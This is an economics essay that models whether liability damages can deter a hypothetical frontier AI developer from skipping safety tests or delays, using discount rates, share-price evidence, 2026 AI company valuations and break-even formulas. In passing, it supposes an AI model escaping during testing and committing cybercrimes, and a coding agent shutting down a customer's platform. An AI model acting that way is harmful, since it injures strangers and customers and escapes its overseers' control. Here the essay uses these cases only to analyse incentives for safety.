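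| Time until payment | At 5% a year | At 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years, slightly longer than PG&E took | $27 billion | $22 billion |
| 8 years, as in the example | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| 20 years, about as long as Exxon's punitive damages took | $11 billion | $1.5 billion |

### Why a race makes delay matter more

A frontier developer may discount damages due in eight years more heavily than an oil company would. It may expect the race to be over by then, and cash helps it win only before that, whereas an oil company can expect to be in much the same business when the bill arrives. Suppose spending another $1 billion on computing power would raise the invented developer's chance of leading by 0.1 percentage points. With a value gap of $2.5 trillion, that increase is worth $2.5 billion. If the developer can't raise more money from investors, a dollar in hand is worth $2.50 to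 it, and a dollar owed after the race costs it only 40 cents today, before any ordinary discounting.

The people who make the choice may also have left the company before the judgment. A chief executive who sells all her shares in year three gains from a successful release but loses nothing if the company pays damages in year eight. Buyers would offer less for her shares if they knew the company was taking large risks, but outsiders seldom know which tests a developer skipped.

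Some people in the industry expect AI to transform the economy so much that debts will hardly matter afterwards. OpenAI once warned investors that it might be difficult to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. An executive might think there is a 10% chance each year that debts will stop mattering, either because everyone has become rich or because the courts have stopped working. That belief has the same effect as adding 10 percentage points to the discount rate. At 25% a year for eight years, the $100 billion award counts as about $4 billion.

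But that belief should also make the prize less attractive. Most of the developer's $3 trillion value as the leader comes from profits it would earn years later. If money stops mattering before the judgment, many of those profits will also come too late to matter. The belief favours racing mainly for executives who can sell their shares soon after winning, or who want to lead for reasons other than money, such as influence over how the technology develops.

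### Interest on the award

Interest can make up for much of the delay. In 2009 an appeal court ordered Exxon to pay interest on the $507.5 million in punitive damages from September 1996, when the trial court entered its original judgment, according to ELR's *Baker v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2009). The Los Angeles Times reported that at 5.9% a year the interest came to about $480 million, nearly doubling the bill. The court also made Exxon bear the almost $70 million it had spent on a bond guaranteeing payment while it appealed. But Exxon owed no interest on the punitive damages for the seven years between the spill and the 1996 judgment.

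Delay would save the developer nothing if interest ran from the date of the harm at the developer's own discount rate. With interest at 5.9% and a discount rate of 15%, each dollar of damages would count as 48 cents instead of 30, and the $100 billion award would count as about $14 billion. With the same interest and a 5% discount rate, delay would slightly increase the developer's cost.

Victims cannot count on interest from the date of the harm, though. In California, a jury in a tort case can usually decide whether to add interest to compensation for property losses. After judgment, federal courts set the interest rate at the yield on one-year Treasury securities, while California courts apply 10% to most judgments.

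### What happened to BP's shares

Shareholders can lose money long before a court orders anyone to pay, because investors offer less for the shares once liability looks likely. Managers who own shares therefore have a reason to care about a judgment that is years away. BP is a good test of this argument because investors knew within weeks of the Deepwater Horizon spill that it would owe a great deal, yet it is still paying today.

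BP's shares fell a long way, but not immediately. An event study in VoxEU's *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* puts the loss over one week at only about 6%, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The shares fell further as the leak continued and BP's attempts to stop it failed. BP announced one failure on a Saturday, and its market value fell by $20 billion on the Tuesday, when trading resumed, according to CNNMoney (2010). On 25 June Associated Press (2010) reported that the shares had dropped from $60.48 on the day of the explosion to as low as $27.07. BP had lost more than $100 billion of market value in under ten weeks.

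That loss was larger than the roughly $65 billion the spill eventually cost, so investors did not ignore payments that were years away. But they were also reacting to the threat to BP's dividend and to the chance that the leak would get much worse, and part of the loss was temporary.

*Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022) compared BP's returns with those of a weighted mix of 187 large companies that had together resembled BP before the spill. It found no statistically significant effect in the first two years or in the following five. But the test could easily have missed a large effect, because many of the comparison companies' returns also moved in ways the method did not predict. A second method suggested that BP's shares did about 27% worse than expected over two years, but this was not statistically significant either. BP was worth about $170 billion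 in 2009, so a 27% loss would be about $46 billion. This is close to the $40.9 billion pre-tax charge for the spill in BP's *Final Results Part 1 of 2* for 2010. The match may be luck, but we would expect it if investors had priced the cost of the spill fairly accurately once the panic passed.

A fall in the share price therefore brings the loss forward, but only at its present value. After the hypothetical developer's accident, investors who discounted at 5% would value the expected award at $20 billion. That is 2% of a $1 trillion company, a drop executives might hardly notice among the ordinary movements of an AI company's shares. If customers also left, the shares could fall much further, but that could happen even without a lawsuit.

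### When a company must record the loss

Accounting rules can also make a company recognise damages before it pays them. Under US rules, it must record a loss, usually called a reserve, once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. BP, which follows broadly similar international rules, took its $40.9 billion charge about five years before the judge signed the main settlement.

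BP's liability was unusually clear, because the Oil Pollution Act made it responsible for the spill whether or not it had been careless. The hypothetical developer's victims start with a 30% chance of winning, which rises to 40% once they trace the harm to the model and to 50% once the suit survives dismissal. The loss might therefore not count as probable until the jury reached a verdict. Before then, the developer would normally have to tell investors about the lawsuit but would not have to subtract anything from its profits.

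Recording the loss wouldn't set aside any money for the victims either. A reserve lowers a company's reported profits, but the developer could still spend the cash on chips.

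## Putting a value on winning, and on a few weeks' lead

At a 15% discount rate and with an eight-year wait, the $100 billion award counts for only about $9 billion, even once the accident has happened. The other side of the inequality is Δw × G, the drop in the developer's chance of leading multiplied by the gap between its value as the leader and its value otherwise. No company publishes Δw or G. The best place to start is the price investors pay for frontier developers, although that price blends the two values.

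### What investors pay

Anthropic has the clearest price, because in November 2026 it became the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the offering raised $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company, and that Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

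A week earlier, when Anthropic was proposing $70 to $78 a share, news reports valued the company at either about $1 trillion or about $1.4 trillion in the same offering. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave a maximum of $1.02 trillion. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* explains that this figure counts only the 13.09 billion shares Anthropic expected to have outstanding after the sale. The "fully diluted" value also counts options, stock units and other securities, held by employees and others, that may become shares later. That value was $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, which implies roughly 18 billion shares.

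The two counts also explain the conflicting figures for Anthropic's first day of trading. At about $97 a share, 18 billion shares are worth $1.75 trillion and 13.09 billion are worth $1.27 trillion. The fully diluted figure is closer to the value of the whole business, since people with stock units also have a stake in its future. It is somewhat too high, because option holders must pay for their shares and employees who leave early may forfeit some of theirs.

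| Company | Value | Date in 2026 | Other large businesses included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $2.2 trillion fully diluted, or $1.6 trillion on outstanding shares | 3 December | None |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Early November | None |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | About $1.95 trillion | 19 November | Rockets and satellite internet |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | More than $1.6 trillion | 20 November | Search, advertising and cloud computing |

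OpenAI's figure comes from a private sale of shares. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, notes that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The SpaceX figure is from ABC News, and the lower limit for Alphabet is from Dina, who lists it among six US companies worth more than Anthropic. SpaceX and Alphabet would be worth a great deal even if they gave up on AI, so their valuations are weak evidence of what winning the AI race is worth.

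These values also move quickly. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after their debut and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On the fully diluted count, the company's market value rose by almost $600 billion in about a week.

### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's current business could not justify such prices. The company had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

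Very little of that loss was money spent. Anthropic recorded such a large loss largely because investors had come to think it was worth more. It had raised funds partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender can swap a $1 billion note for shares worth $1 billion, and the shares then triple in value, the company owes something worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although no cash has left its account. Such changes in the value of notes and similar instruments produced $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, found another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments.

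Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, and computing accounted for over half of its expenses. Revenue then reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, so investors on 3 December were valuing it at roughly 32 times its yearly revenue, or $2.2 trillion. It would need a yearly profit of $110 billion to be worth 20 times its profit at that valuation, so shareholders are mostly paying for profit it doesn't yet make.

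Anthropic has also committed to spend $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Singh, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A single equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion over five years, according to Franzen. 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, and many customers have no long-term commitment, so they could switch to a rival while Anthropic still had to pay for the chips.

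Commitments like these widen the value gap. A leader can use the chips profitably, but a developer that falls behind may have to pay for capacity it no longer needs. If the hypothetical developer could save $200 billion by cancelling that capacity, it would be worth $0.7 trillion after falling behind instead of $0.5 trillion, and the gap would shrink from $2.5 trillion to $2.3 trillion.

### Trillions and quadrillions

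Some published estimates of the value of winning are far larger than any company's stock market value. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an essay critical of Amodei's proposals, mentions that Anthropic has boasted of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, and news reports in August put it higher. A total addressable market is the total revenue all sellers would collect if every possible customer bought. Thirty trillion dollars is roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

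Suppose a developer eventually wins a tenth of that $30 trillion market and keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. It would earn $600 billion a year and, at 20 times profit, be worth $12 trillion. If it takes 20 years to reach that value, the company is worth about $1.8 trillion today at a discount rate of 10% a year. So someone could believe the $30 trillion claim and still think Anthropic's shares are expensive.

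The computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a much higher number in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He supposed that human-level AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, by the standards of rich countries. This would raise world output about tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. An extra $674 trillion a year, continuing forever and discounted at 5%, has a present value of

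$674 trillion / 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

or $13.5 quadrillion. The sum treats the whole increase as if it began at once. If it began in 20 years, the present value would be about $5 quadrillion.

Russell's figure measures the gain to humanity, while Anthropic's measures potential revenue. These quantities can differ widely even for a single sale. Suppose a customer would pay up to $500 to have a contract checked, an AI developer charges $20, and the computing costs $12. The developer's revenue is $20 and its profit is $8. The benefit to society is $488, the value of the work minus its cost, and the customer gets $480 of that. If rivals push the price down to $13, the developer's profit falls to $1, but the benefit to society is still $488.

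### How much innovators keep

In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated how the gains from innovation were divided between innovators and their customers. He studied US business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept all the savings from finding cheaper ways to make things, profits would have risen by the same amount. Profits rose much less, so most of the savings must have reached customers through lower prices. Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain. He estimated that they captured around 7% at first, and that competition then reduced their extra profits by about 20% a year.

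If AI developers kept Nordhaus's 2.2% of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion, they would have about $300 trillion, still a hundred times what the invented developer is worth as the leader. But they would have to split it among themselves and with chipmakers and cloud companies, which would also count as innovators.

A leading AI developer might keep more than 2.2%. Nordhaus averaged over the whole economy, including many small improvements that anyone could copy, and a few innovators have always kept a far larger share than the average. He also counted only profits above a normal return on investment, while a share price includes the normal return, and his data end in 2001. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that in 1980 the average US company's prices were 21% above the cost of producing one more unit, and that by 2016 they were 61% above it. Other economists dispute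 the size of that increase, which depends on which expenses count as production costs. But if the estimate is even partly right, companies now find it easier to keep what they gain.

The share could also be lower. Productivity grows partly because of public research and schooling, and Nordhaus's method does not separate their effects from those of private innovation. AI developers also copy one another's methods faster than most manufacturers could.

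### What a share price averages

The invented developer's $1 trillion valuation averages over winning and losing, with a 20% chance of leading:

0.2 × $3 trillion + 0.8 × $0.5 trillion = $1 trillion

Anyone who used that valuation as the prize, instead of the $2.5 trillion value gap, would make the prize less than half as large.

Nobody can calculate the gap from the $1 trillion without knowing the odds. A 10% chance of $5.5 trillion and a 90% chance of $0.5 trillion also average $1 trillion, with a gap of $5 trillion. Equal chances of $1.2 trillion and $0.8 trillion give the same average, with a gap of only $0.4 trillion. Raising the chance of leading by one percentage point is worth $50 billion in the first case and $4 billion in the second.

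High prices for several developers at once also do not show whether investors expect a single winner. If investors knew that one of five evenly matched companies would end up worth $5 trillion and the others nothing, each would be worth $1 trillion today. The price would be the same if investors expected all five to share the market and end up worth $1 trillion each.

The people deciding whether to delay a model may value winning differently from investors. An executive who finds Russell's reasoning persuasive might believe that leading is worth $30 trillion more than not leading, so each percentage point of the chance of leading would be worth $300 billion. If she controls the company, the inequality should use her estimate of G. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so a low share price would not by itself force them to change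 course.

### The cost of six weeks

If a six-week delay lowers the invented developer's chance of leading by one percentage point, it has an expected cost of $25 billion, or 1% of the value gap. The one point is an assumption, and how reasonable it is depends on how close the race is. To see why, suppose the developer that first reaches some decisive capability becomes the leader. Nobody knows how far apart the invented developer and its fastest rival will finish, so let the gap between them follow a bell curve, placed so that the developer has a 20% chance of finishing first. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the gap is. A six-week delay then has these effects:

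| Standard deviation of the finishing gap | Chance of leading lost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.1 percentage points | $26 billion |
| 1 year | 3.1 percentage points | $77 billion |
| 6 months | 5.8 percentage points | $145 billion |

The $25 billion figure therefore applies to a race that is still wide open. In a very close race that is nearly over, losing the same six weeks would cost several times as much, so a developer might be most reluctant to pause when its models were becoming most dangerous.

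The developer would also lose some sales during the delay. A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue takes in about $8 billion in six weeks, but it would lose only part of that, because customers would keep using its existing models.

Share prices are unlikely to show whether $25 billion is about right. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), the same day Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors may have liked the delay, not cared about it, or bought for other reasons, since chip shares also rose. The day's gain was worth roughly $260 billion on the fully diluted share count, so a $25 billion loss would have been hard to detect.

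### Does the winner take all?

A value gap of $2.5 trillion implies that leading is worth six times as much as not leading. The main argument for such a large difference is that AI is speeding up AI research. A developer with a better model can use it to write code, run experiments and train the next model sooner.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and each doubles its pace of research when its models become good enough to help. The follower still reaches every point three months after the leader. But each developer now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six, so the leader's model is further ahead of its rival's. If customers or armies care about having the best model available, the same three-month lead becomes more valuable.

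Scarce computing power could also lengthen a lead of a few weeks. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply. A leader with high revenue and a high share price can sign contracts for chips that its rivals then cannot get. But suppliers have good reasons to keep several developers in business, and Google, one of the biggest suppliers, is also a competitor. It sells computing power to Anthropic and owns some of its shares, while designing its own chips and training its own models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion and that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

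The lead has changed hands before. In the autumn of 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. A year later Anthropic had the higher valuation and took in $17 billion in a quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic also had 55% of business spending on language model APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share, but OpenAI still led among consumers. So a company that falls behind can catch up, and different companies can lead in different markets.

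However, frequent lead changes don't rule out a single eventual winner. If a future model gives its developer a permanent lead, the order of the companies in 2026 will not have mattered much.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by some months. A customer willing to use older abilities can get them for little more than the cost of the computing, so the leader can charge a premium only for what is newer. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) mentions that Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo around the start of December. Amazon is well placed to offer Anthropic's customers something cheaper because it is one of three cloud companies whose marketplaces handle nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, according to Nolan.

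Prices for older AI abilities have fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index* found that the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Axios reported in June 2026 that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking for cheaper models. But revenue doesn't have to fall with the price of each task. Anthropic's existing customers keep finding more uses for its models, so they have been spending about nine times as much as a year before, by EconoTimes's figure.

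Axios also thought a winner-take-all market unlikely, but its reason was that most large investors will buy shares in all the big AI companies. That concerns the market for shares more than the market for AI. Investors who own shares in every company have less reason to worry about which one wins, but a single company may still take the whole AI market.

On present evidence, AI looks like a business with several rich sellers whose advantages last only months, so a sixfold difference between leading and not leading seems too large. The argument for keeping the sixfold figure depends almost entirely on what faster research will do later, which no one can test using today's revenues.

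### The value of a close second

The $25 billion figure also assumes that a developer that narrowly misses the lead is worth no more than one that misses it badly. The $0.5 trillion is an average over every way of not leading, from finishing second, a week behind, to dropping out. But a six-week delay changes the result only in races the developer would otherwise have won by less than six weeks, and in those it finishes a close second, with a model almost as good as the leader's.

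Suppose a close second is worth more than $0.5 trillion. Such finishes are rare enough that the average can stay where it is, along with today's $1 trillion valuation. But the delay becomes much cheaper:

| Value of the leader | Value of a close second | Expected cost of losing one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $25 billion |
| $3 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion |
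| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $10 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $3 billion |

This may be the assumption that matters most on the left side of the inequality. One of the lower rows suits someone who expects AI companies to resemble airlines or carmakers. The first row suits someone who expects a lead of a few weeks to become permanent, though they should probably also raise the number of percentage points lost to a six-week delay. The resulting estimates could easily differ by a factor of fifty: the delay costs $3 billion if a close second is worth $2.7 trillion and one point is at stake, but $145 billion if the lead is permanent and the race is the closest in the earlier table.

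### Reasons to win besides money

Frontier developers also want to lead for reasons that share prices don't reflect. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements over governance and AI safety, and a developer with that history may sincerely believe that if it slowed down, a less careful rival would win.

The law lets Anthropic act on such beliefs because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors.

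The same calculation can include this motive. Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe if it leads and a 10% chance if a rival does. A drop of one percentage point in its chance of leading then raises the overall chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, as in the earlier example, the added expected cost is $8 billion. The developer would treat the six-week delay as costing $33 billion instead of $25 billion, and much more if it thought everyone might die.

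But a developer that cares about catastrophe should also care about the risk it creates itself. Suppose the six weeks would cut the risk of catastrophe if it leads from 5% to 4%. The developer leads about one time in five, so this lowers the overall risk by about 0.2 percentage points, four times the risk that the delay adds by helping rivals. On these numbers, fear of a careless rival justifies skipping the precaution only if it would cut the risk under the developer's own leadership by less than about a quarter of a percentage point.

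It also depends on the developer judging itself fairly. Every company in the race can believe that the others are less careful, but they can't all be right. Amodei has warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it matters less to him than Anthropic's commercial ambitions, noting that he was not worried enough to delay the share offering. For a developer convinced that it is the safest, the careful choice and the profitable one are the same, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether caution or profit motivates it.

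Staff reactions may have the opposite effect. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that some might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Researchers are hard to replace, so a developer that openly skipped an important test could lose some of the people it needed to win. Δw might therefore be close to zero, or even negative, for a precaution that the developer's staff insist on.

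## Calculating how large liability must be to change a choice

Setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving for D gives the break-even award:

D = (Δw × G) / (Δh × q × e^(−rT))

If a court would award more than the break-even amount, the developer does better financially by taking the precaution. But if that amount is larger than W, the most the developer can pay, no award will change the choice.

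Suppose the invented developer is considering a safety test, a six-week delay and leaving the race altogether. If the accident happens, it expects a $100 billion award, a 30% chance of having to pay and an eight-year wait, and it discounts at 15% a year. A precaution that makes the accident 0.5 percentage points less likely then removes

0.005 × 0.3 × 0.30 × $100 billion ≈ $45 million

of expected liability.

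### A $20 million test

If the test costs $20 million and takes up nobody else's time, the developer saves $25 million by running it. The break-even award is

$20 million / (0.005 × 0.3 × 0.30) ≈ $44 billion

Liability is large enough to change the developer's choice here, but only by a small margin. The largest payments on record, however, suggest that a realistic award might be $25 billion to $40 billion. Even at $40 billion, the test would remove only $18 million of liability, less than its $20 million price, so the developer would skip it. Yet reducing the chance of a $100 billion accident by half a percentage point prevents $500 million in expected harm, 25 times the price of the test.

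The test also can't delay the release for long. If a six-week delay costs $25 billion, spread evenly, each hour costs about $25 million, so a test that delays the release by more than an hour would cost more than it saves. Liability of this size can justify tests that run alongside other work, but hardly any that the release has to wait for.

### A six-week delay

The delay lowers the developer's chance of leading by one percentage point, which costs it $25 billion. The break-even award is about $55 trillion, nearly half of the world's annual output.

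Since the developer could never pay that, a better question is what the largest possible judgment would achieve. A judgment that took the entire $1 trillion company would make the half-point reduction in risk worth only about $450 million. Against that judgment, the delay pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of the accident by

$25 billion / (0.3 × 0.30 × $1 trillion) ≈ 28 percentage points

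If the accident had already halved the company's value, the figure would be 55 points. A developer that believed its model was that dangerous would presumably have reasons to wait other than lawsuits.

Negligence law may not help much either. Under Learned Hand's formula, skipping the test is plainly negligent, since the test's $20 million burden is far less than the $500 million of expected harm it prevents. But if the jury accepts $25 billion as the burden of the delay, skipping the delay is not negligent, so the victims would probably lose and q would be closer to zero than to 0.3. They could argue that a lead lost to a competitor should not count as a burden, but no court has ruled on that argument in a case about AI.

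### Leaving the race

If the developer left the race, it would lose its 20% chance of leading, worth $500 billion. If leaving removed the same half a percentage point of accident risk, the break-even award would be about $1,100 trillion. Leaving removes all of the developer's accident risk, but even if that risk were 2%, the break-even award would be about $280 trillion.

Leaving the race would probably cost the developer more than $500 billion. The estimate that it is worth $0.5 trillion if it does not lead is an average that includes cases where it finishes a close second, which would not happen if it stopped training frontier models. It would still owe money for chips, and many of its researchers would go elsewhere. If it were worth $0.3 trillion after leaving the race, the cost would be $700 billion.

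Even a certain accident would not change this choice if the developer had only a 30% chance of paying damages and would pay them eight years later. If the victims sued for the company's entire value, the expected damages would be worth about $90 billion today, less than a fifth of even the lower cost of leaving. If payment were certain and immediate, the developer would leave only if the chance of a ruinous accident were above 50%, or above 70% at the higher cost of leaving.

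Under negligence, liability might give the developer no reason to leave the race, since a firm that takes proper care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Shavell suggests that courts could set the standard of care higher than usual for firms that find care very expensive, which would make the activity unprofitable for the most dangerous of them. But a court would need a good idea of which developers those were.

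### Matching the harm or outweighing the prize

Most economists would not want an award of $55 trillion, even if the developer could pay it. In the standard theory of liability, a company should pay for the harm it causes and skip any precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

By that standard, damages have to be larger than the harm only to make up for the cases victims lose and for the wait. If H is the harm,

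D = H / (q × e^(−rT)) = H / (0.3 × 0.30) ≈ 11 × H

The chance of escaping payment and the eight-year wait each account for a factor of 3.3. The first factor is the multiplier Polinsky and Shavell proposed for punitive damages.

Damages of 11 times the harm are close to what the US Constitution might allow. With a punitive ratio of 9 to 1, total damages are 10 times the harm, and the developer expects to pay about 90 cents for each dollar of harm. But that assumes the jury finds recklessness. Courts are also likely to limit the ratio to about 1 to 1 when the compensation is already huge, which lowers the expected payment to 18 cents. For a $100 billion harm, damages of 11 times the harm would be $1.1 trillion, more than the company is worth. If the company could pay at most $500 billion, it could pay 11 times the harm only for harms of up to about $45 billion.

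Courts could instead try to take away whatever the developer gained by skipping the precaution. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) compared the two approaches in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* and generally preferred damages based on harm. In one of their examples, an act earns someone $100 and has a 50% chance of doing $500 of harm. If a court takes back the $100 only when the harm occurs, the person expects to lose $50 and goes ahead. If the court charges for the harm, the person expects to pay $250 and doesn't. When accidents are rare, the expected loss from giving up the gain falls much further short of the gain itself. A developer that had to give up its $25 billion after an accident would expect to lose only $125 million for half a percentage point of risk, even if payment were certain and immediate.

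Polinsky and Shavell's main argument against basing damages on gain is that a small court error can lead someone to cause great harm. If someone gains $1,000 and the court estimates $950, the person keeps $50 and goes ahead, however terrible the harm. When damages are based on harm, a modest error changes the decision only if the gain and the harm are close. Polinsky and Shavell gave an example of a million people whose gains and harms ranged from $1 to $100. When the court could misjudge each by up to $1, total welfare fell by 32% under damages based on gain but by less than 1% under damages based on harm. When errors about harm could reach $25, welfare still fell by only 4% under damages based on harm.

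The value of winning an AI race is hard to estimate, which is a serious objection to basing damages on it. Estimates of what a six-week delay would cost the hypothetical developer range from $3 billion to $145 billion. The harm from an accident is also hard to measure, but it has already happened by the time a court measures it.

Suppose, then, that the law worked perfectly and the developer bore every dollar of harm. It would take the delay only if

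0.005 × H > $25 billion

which means that the harm must exceed $5 trillion. The $100 billion accident falls short by a factor of 50. Counting all $326 billion of its cost to the public, including the losses that courts would not compensate, the delay prevents $1.6 billion of expected harm and still fails.

Liability for a $16 trillion pandemic would easily be large enough to change the developer's choice, since half a percent of that is $80 billion. But Friedman points out in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that no single AI company could pay for a disaster that large. The hypothetical developer can't pay more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so what it pays can never reach the $5 trillion threshold.

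### Gains taken from rivals

Even a developer that could pay in full for any harm it caused might move too fast, because much of what its shareholders lose from a delay goes to its rivals' shareholders and is not lost to society.

Suppose rivals gain 90% of the $25 billion that the developer loses by delaying. The delay then costs society $2.5 billion, so it is worthwhile if the harm is above $500 billion. The developer counts the full $25 billion, so it delays only if the harm is above $5 trillion. If the harm is between those figures, damages equal to the harm would not make the developer delay, even though society should want it to.

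Gan calls this part of the incentive to race "business stealing." Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, illustrated the same idea with a community in which everyone has rights to 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. One person learns privately that conditions will be good. She sells her rights to bad-year corn, which she knows are worthless, and uses the money to buy rights to another 133 units of good-year corn. She ends up with 333 units, but the community has no more corn than before. She would be willing to spend real resources to learn the news early, even though everyone else would see that spending as a waste.

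Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge of what time would reveal anyway from discoveries that nobody would make without effort. A powerful AI model is a discovery, but if a rival will have an equally good one six weeks later, much of the profit from having it first resembles profit from foreknowledge.

There are also good arguments for the opposite case. In the traditional view, which Hirshleifer also sets out, inventors do too little research because they capture too little of the value they create. Customers get the rest, so they lose out when a new model is delayed. If a six-week delay cost customers $10 billion, the total cost to society would be $12.5 billion, and the delay would be worthwhile only for harms above $2.5 trillion.

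How much customers lose when a developer waits depends on what else they can buy. They lose little if a rival's model is nearly as good, but they may have no substitute if the developer is far ahead. Damages equal to the harm are therefore most likely to be too low in a close race, where the developer loses a lot by waiting and society loses little.

Courts would struggle to correct for this. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell accept that damages above the harm may be needed to remove socially illicit gains, but they are referring to malicious acts, whereas companies are supposed to win customers from competitors. Shavell also calls the idea of illicit gains problematic because it excludes some people's benefits from the measure of social welfare.

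### The developer's own loss

An accident would hurt the developer even if nobody sued. If it drove away enough customers to halve the company's $1 trillion value, cutting the risk by half a percentage point would save

0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

This loss arrives at once and doesn't depend on a jury. At $2.5 billion, it is more than 50 times the $45 million of liability that the same precaution removes. The developer would run the $20 million test for this reason alone, even if it held up the release for four days. But $2.5 billion is only a tenth of the cost of the six-week delay, which would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about five percentage points.

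Whether customers leave depends partly on who gets hurt. In Shavell's analysis, a company will take proper care without any liability if its customers can see how dangerous its product is, because they will pay less for a risky one, but strangers have no such influence. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this distinction to frontier AI. A coding agent that shuts down a customer's main platform harms someone who can cancel a contract, while a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes harms people who may never have bought anything from its developer. The invented developer's accident mostly harms strangers, so a halving may be too pessimistic unless customers also fear for their own systems or a regulator bans the model.

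The $500 billion should include only lost business, because including any fall in the share price that reflects expected damages would count those damages twice. Shareholders also cannot lose more than the company's $1 trillion value, so if lost business accounts for $500 billion, damages can add at most another $500 billion. Half a percentage point of risk can therefore cost shareholders at most 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, in expectation, which is a fifth of what the delay costs.

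The developer's own loss also stops being a reason to wait if a rival would cause the same disaster. Tan models two developers deciding whether to release a powerful system, where a catastrophe would cost each of them D, whoever caused it. A developer that holds back still suffers if the other one releases, so D drops out of the comparison between going first and going second. With a winner-take-all prize, a racing developer releases as soon as the prize is worth more than

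I / π

where I is the cost of releasing and π is the chance that the release is safe. For the two of them together, releasing is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds

(I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose a release costs $100 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each of two developers $1 trillion (D). If they race, a release happens once the prize exceeds $111 billion, although jointly they would prefer to wait until it exceeded $333 billion. Increasing D raises the second threshold but does not change the first.

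Liability can close the gap because it falls only on the developer that releases. In Tan's model, it must equal 2D, here $2 trillion, to cover both the rival's loss and the developer's own, which no longer restrains it. A smaller liability of $500 billion would still help by raising the racing threshold from $111 billion to $167 billion. Tan concedes that 2D is more than anyone could pay for a global catastrophe, and that a leader might accept the liability anyway if losing the race meant losing everything. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the two racers, so the full figure would be higher.

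### Which inputs decide the answer

The table shows the award at which each precaution would break even as one input changes at a time. It excludes the developer's own loss of business.

| Change to the inputs | Break-even award for the $20 million test | Break-even award for the six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $44 billion | $55 trillion |
| q falls to 0.06, as after misuse of an open-weight model | $221 billion | $277 trillion |
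| q rises to 1 | $13 billion | $17 trillion |
| r falls to 5% | $20 billion | $25 trillion |
| r rises to 25% | $99 billion | $123 trillion |
| T falls to 2 years | $18 billion | $22 trillion |
| T rises to 20 years | $268 billion | $335 trillion |
| Δh falls to 0.1 percentage points | $221 billion | $277 trillion |
| Δh rises to 5 percentage points | $4.4 billion | $5.5 trillion |
| Δw falls to 0.1 percentage points | No change | $5.5 trillion |
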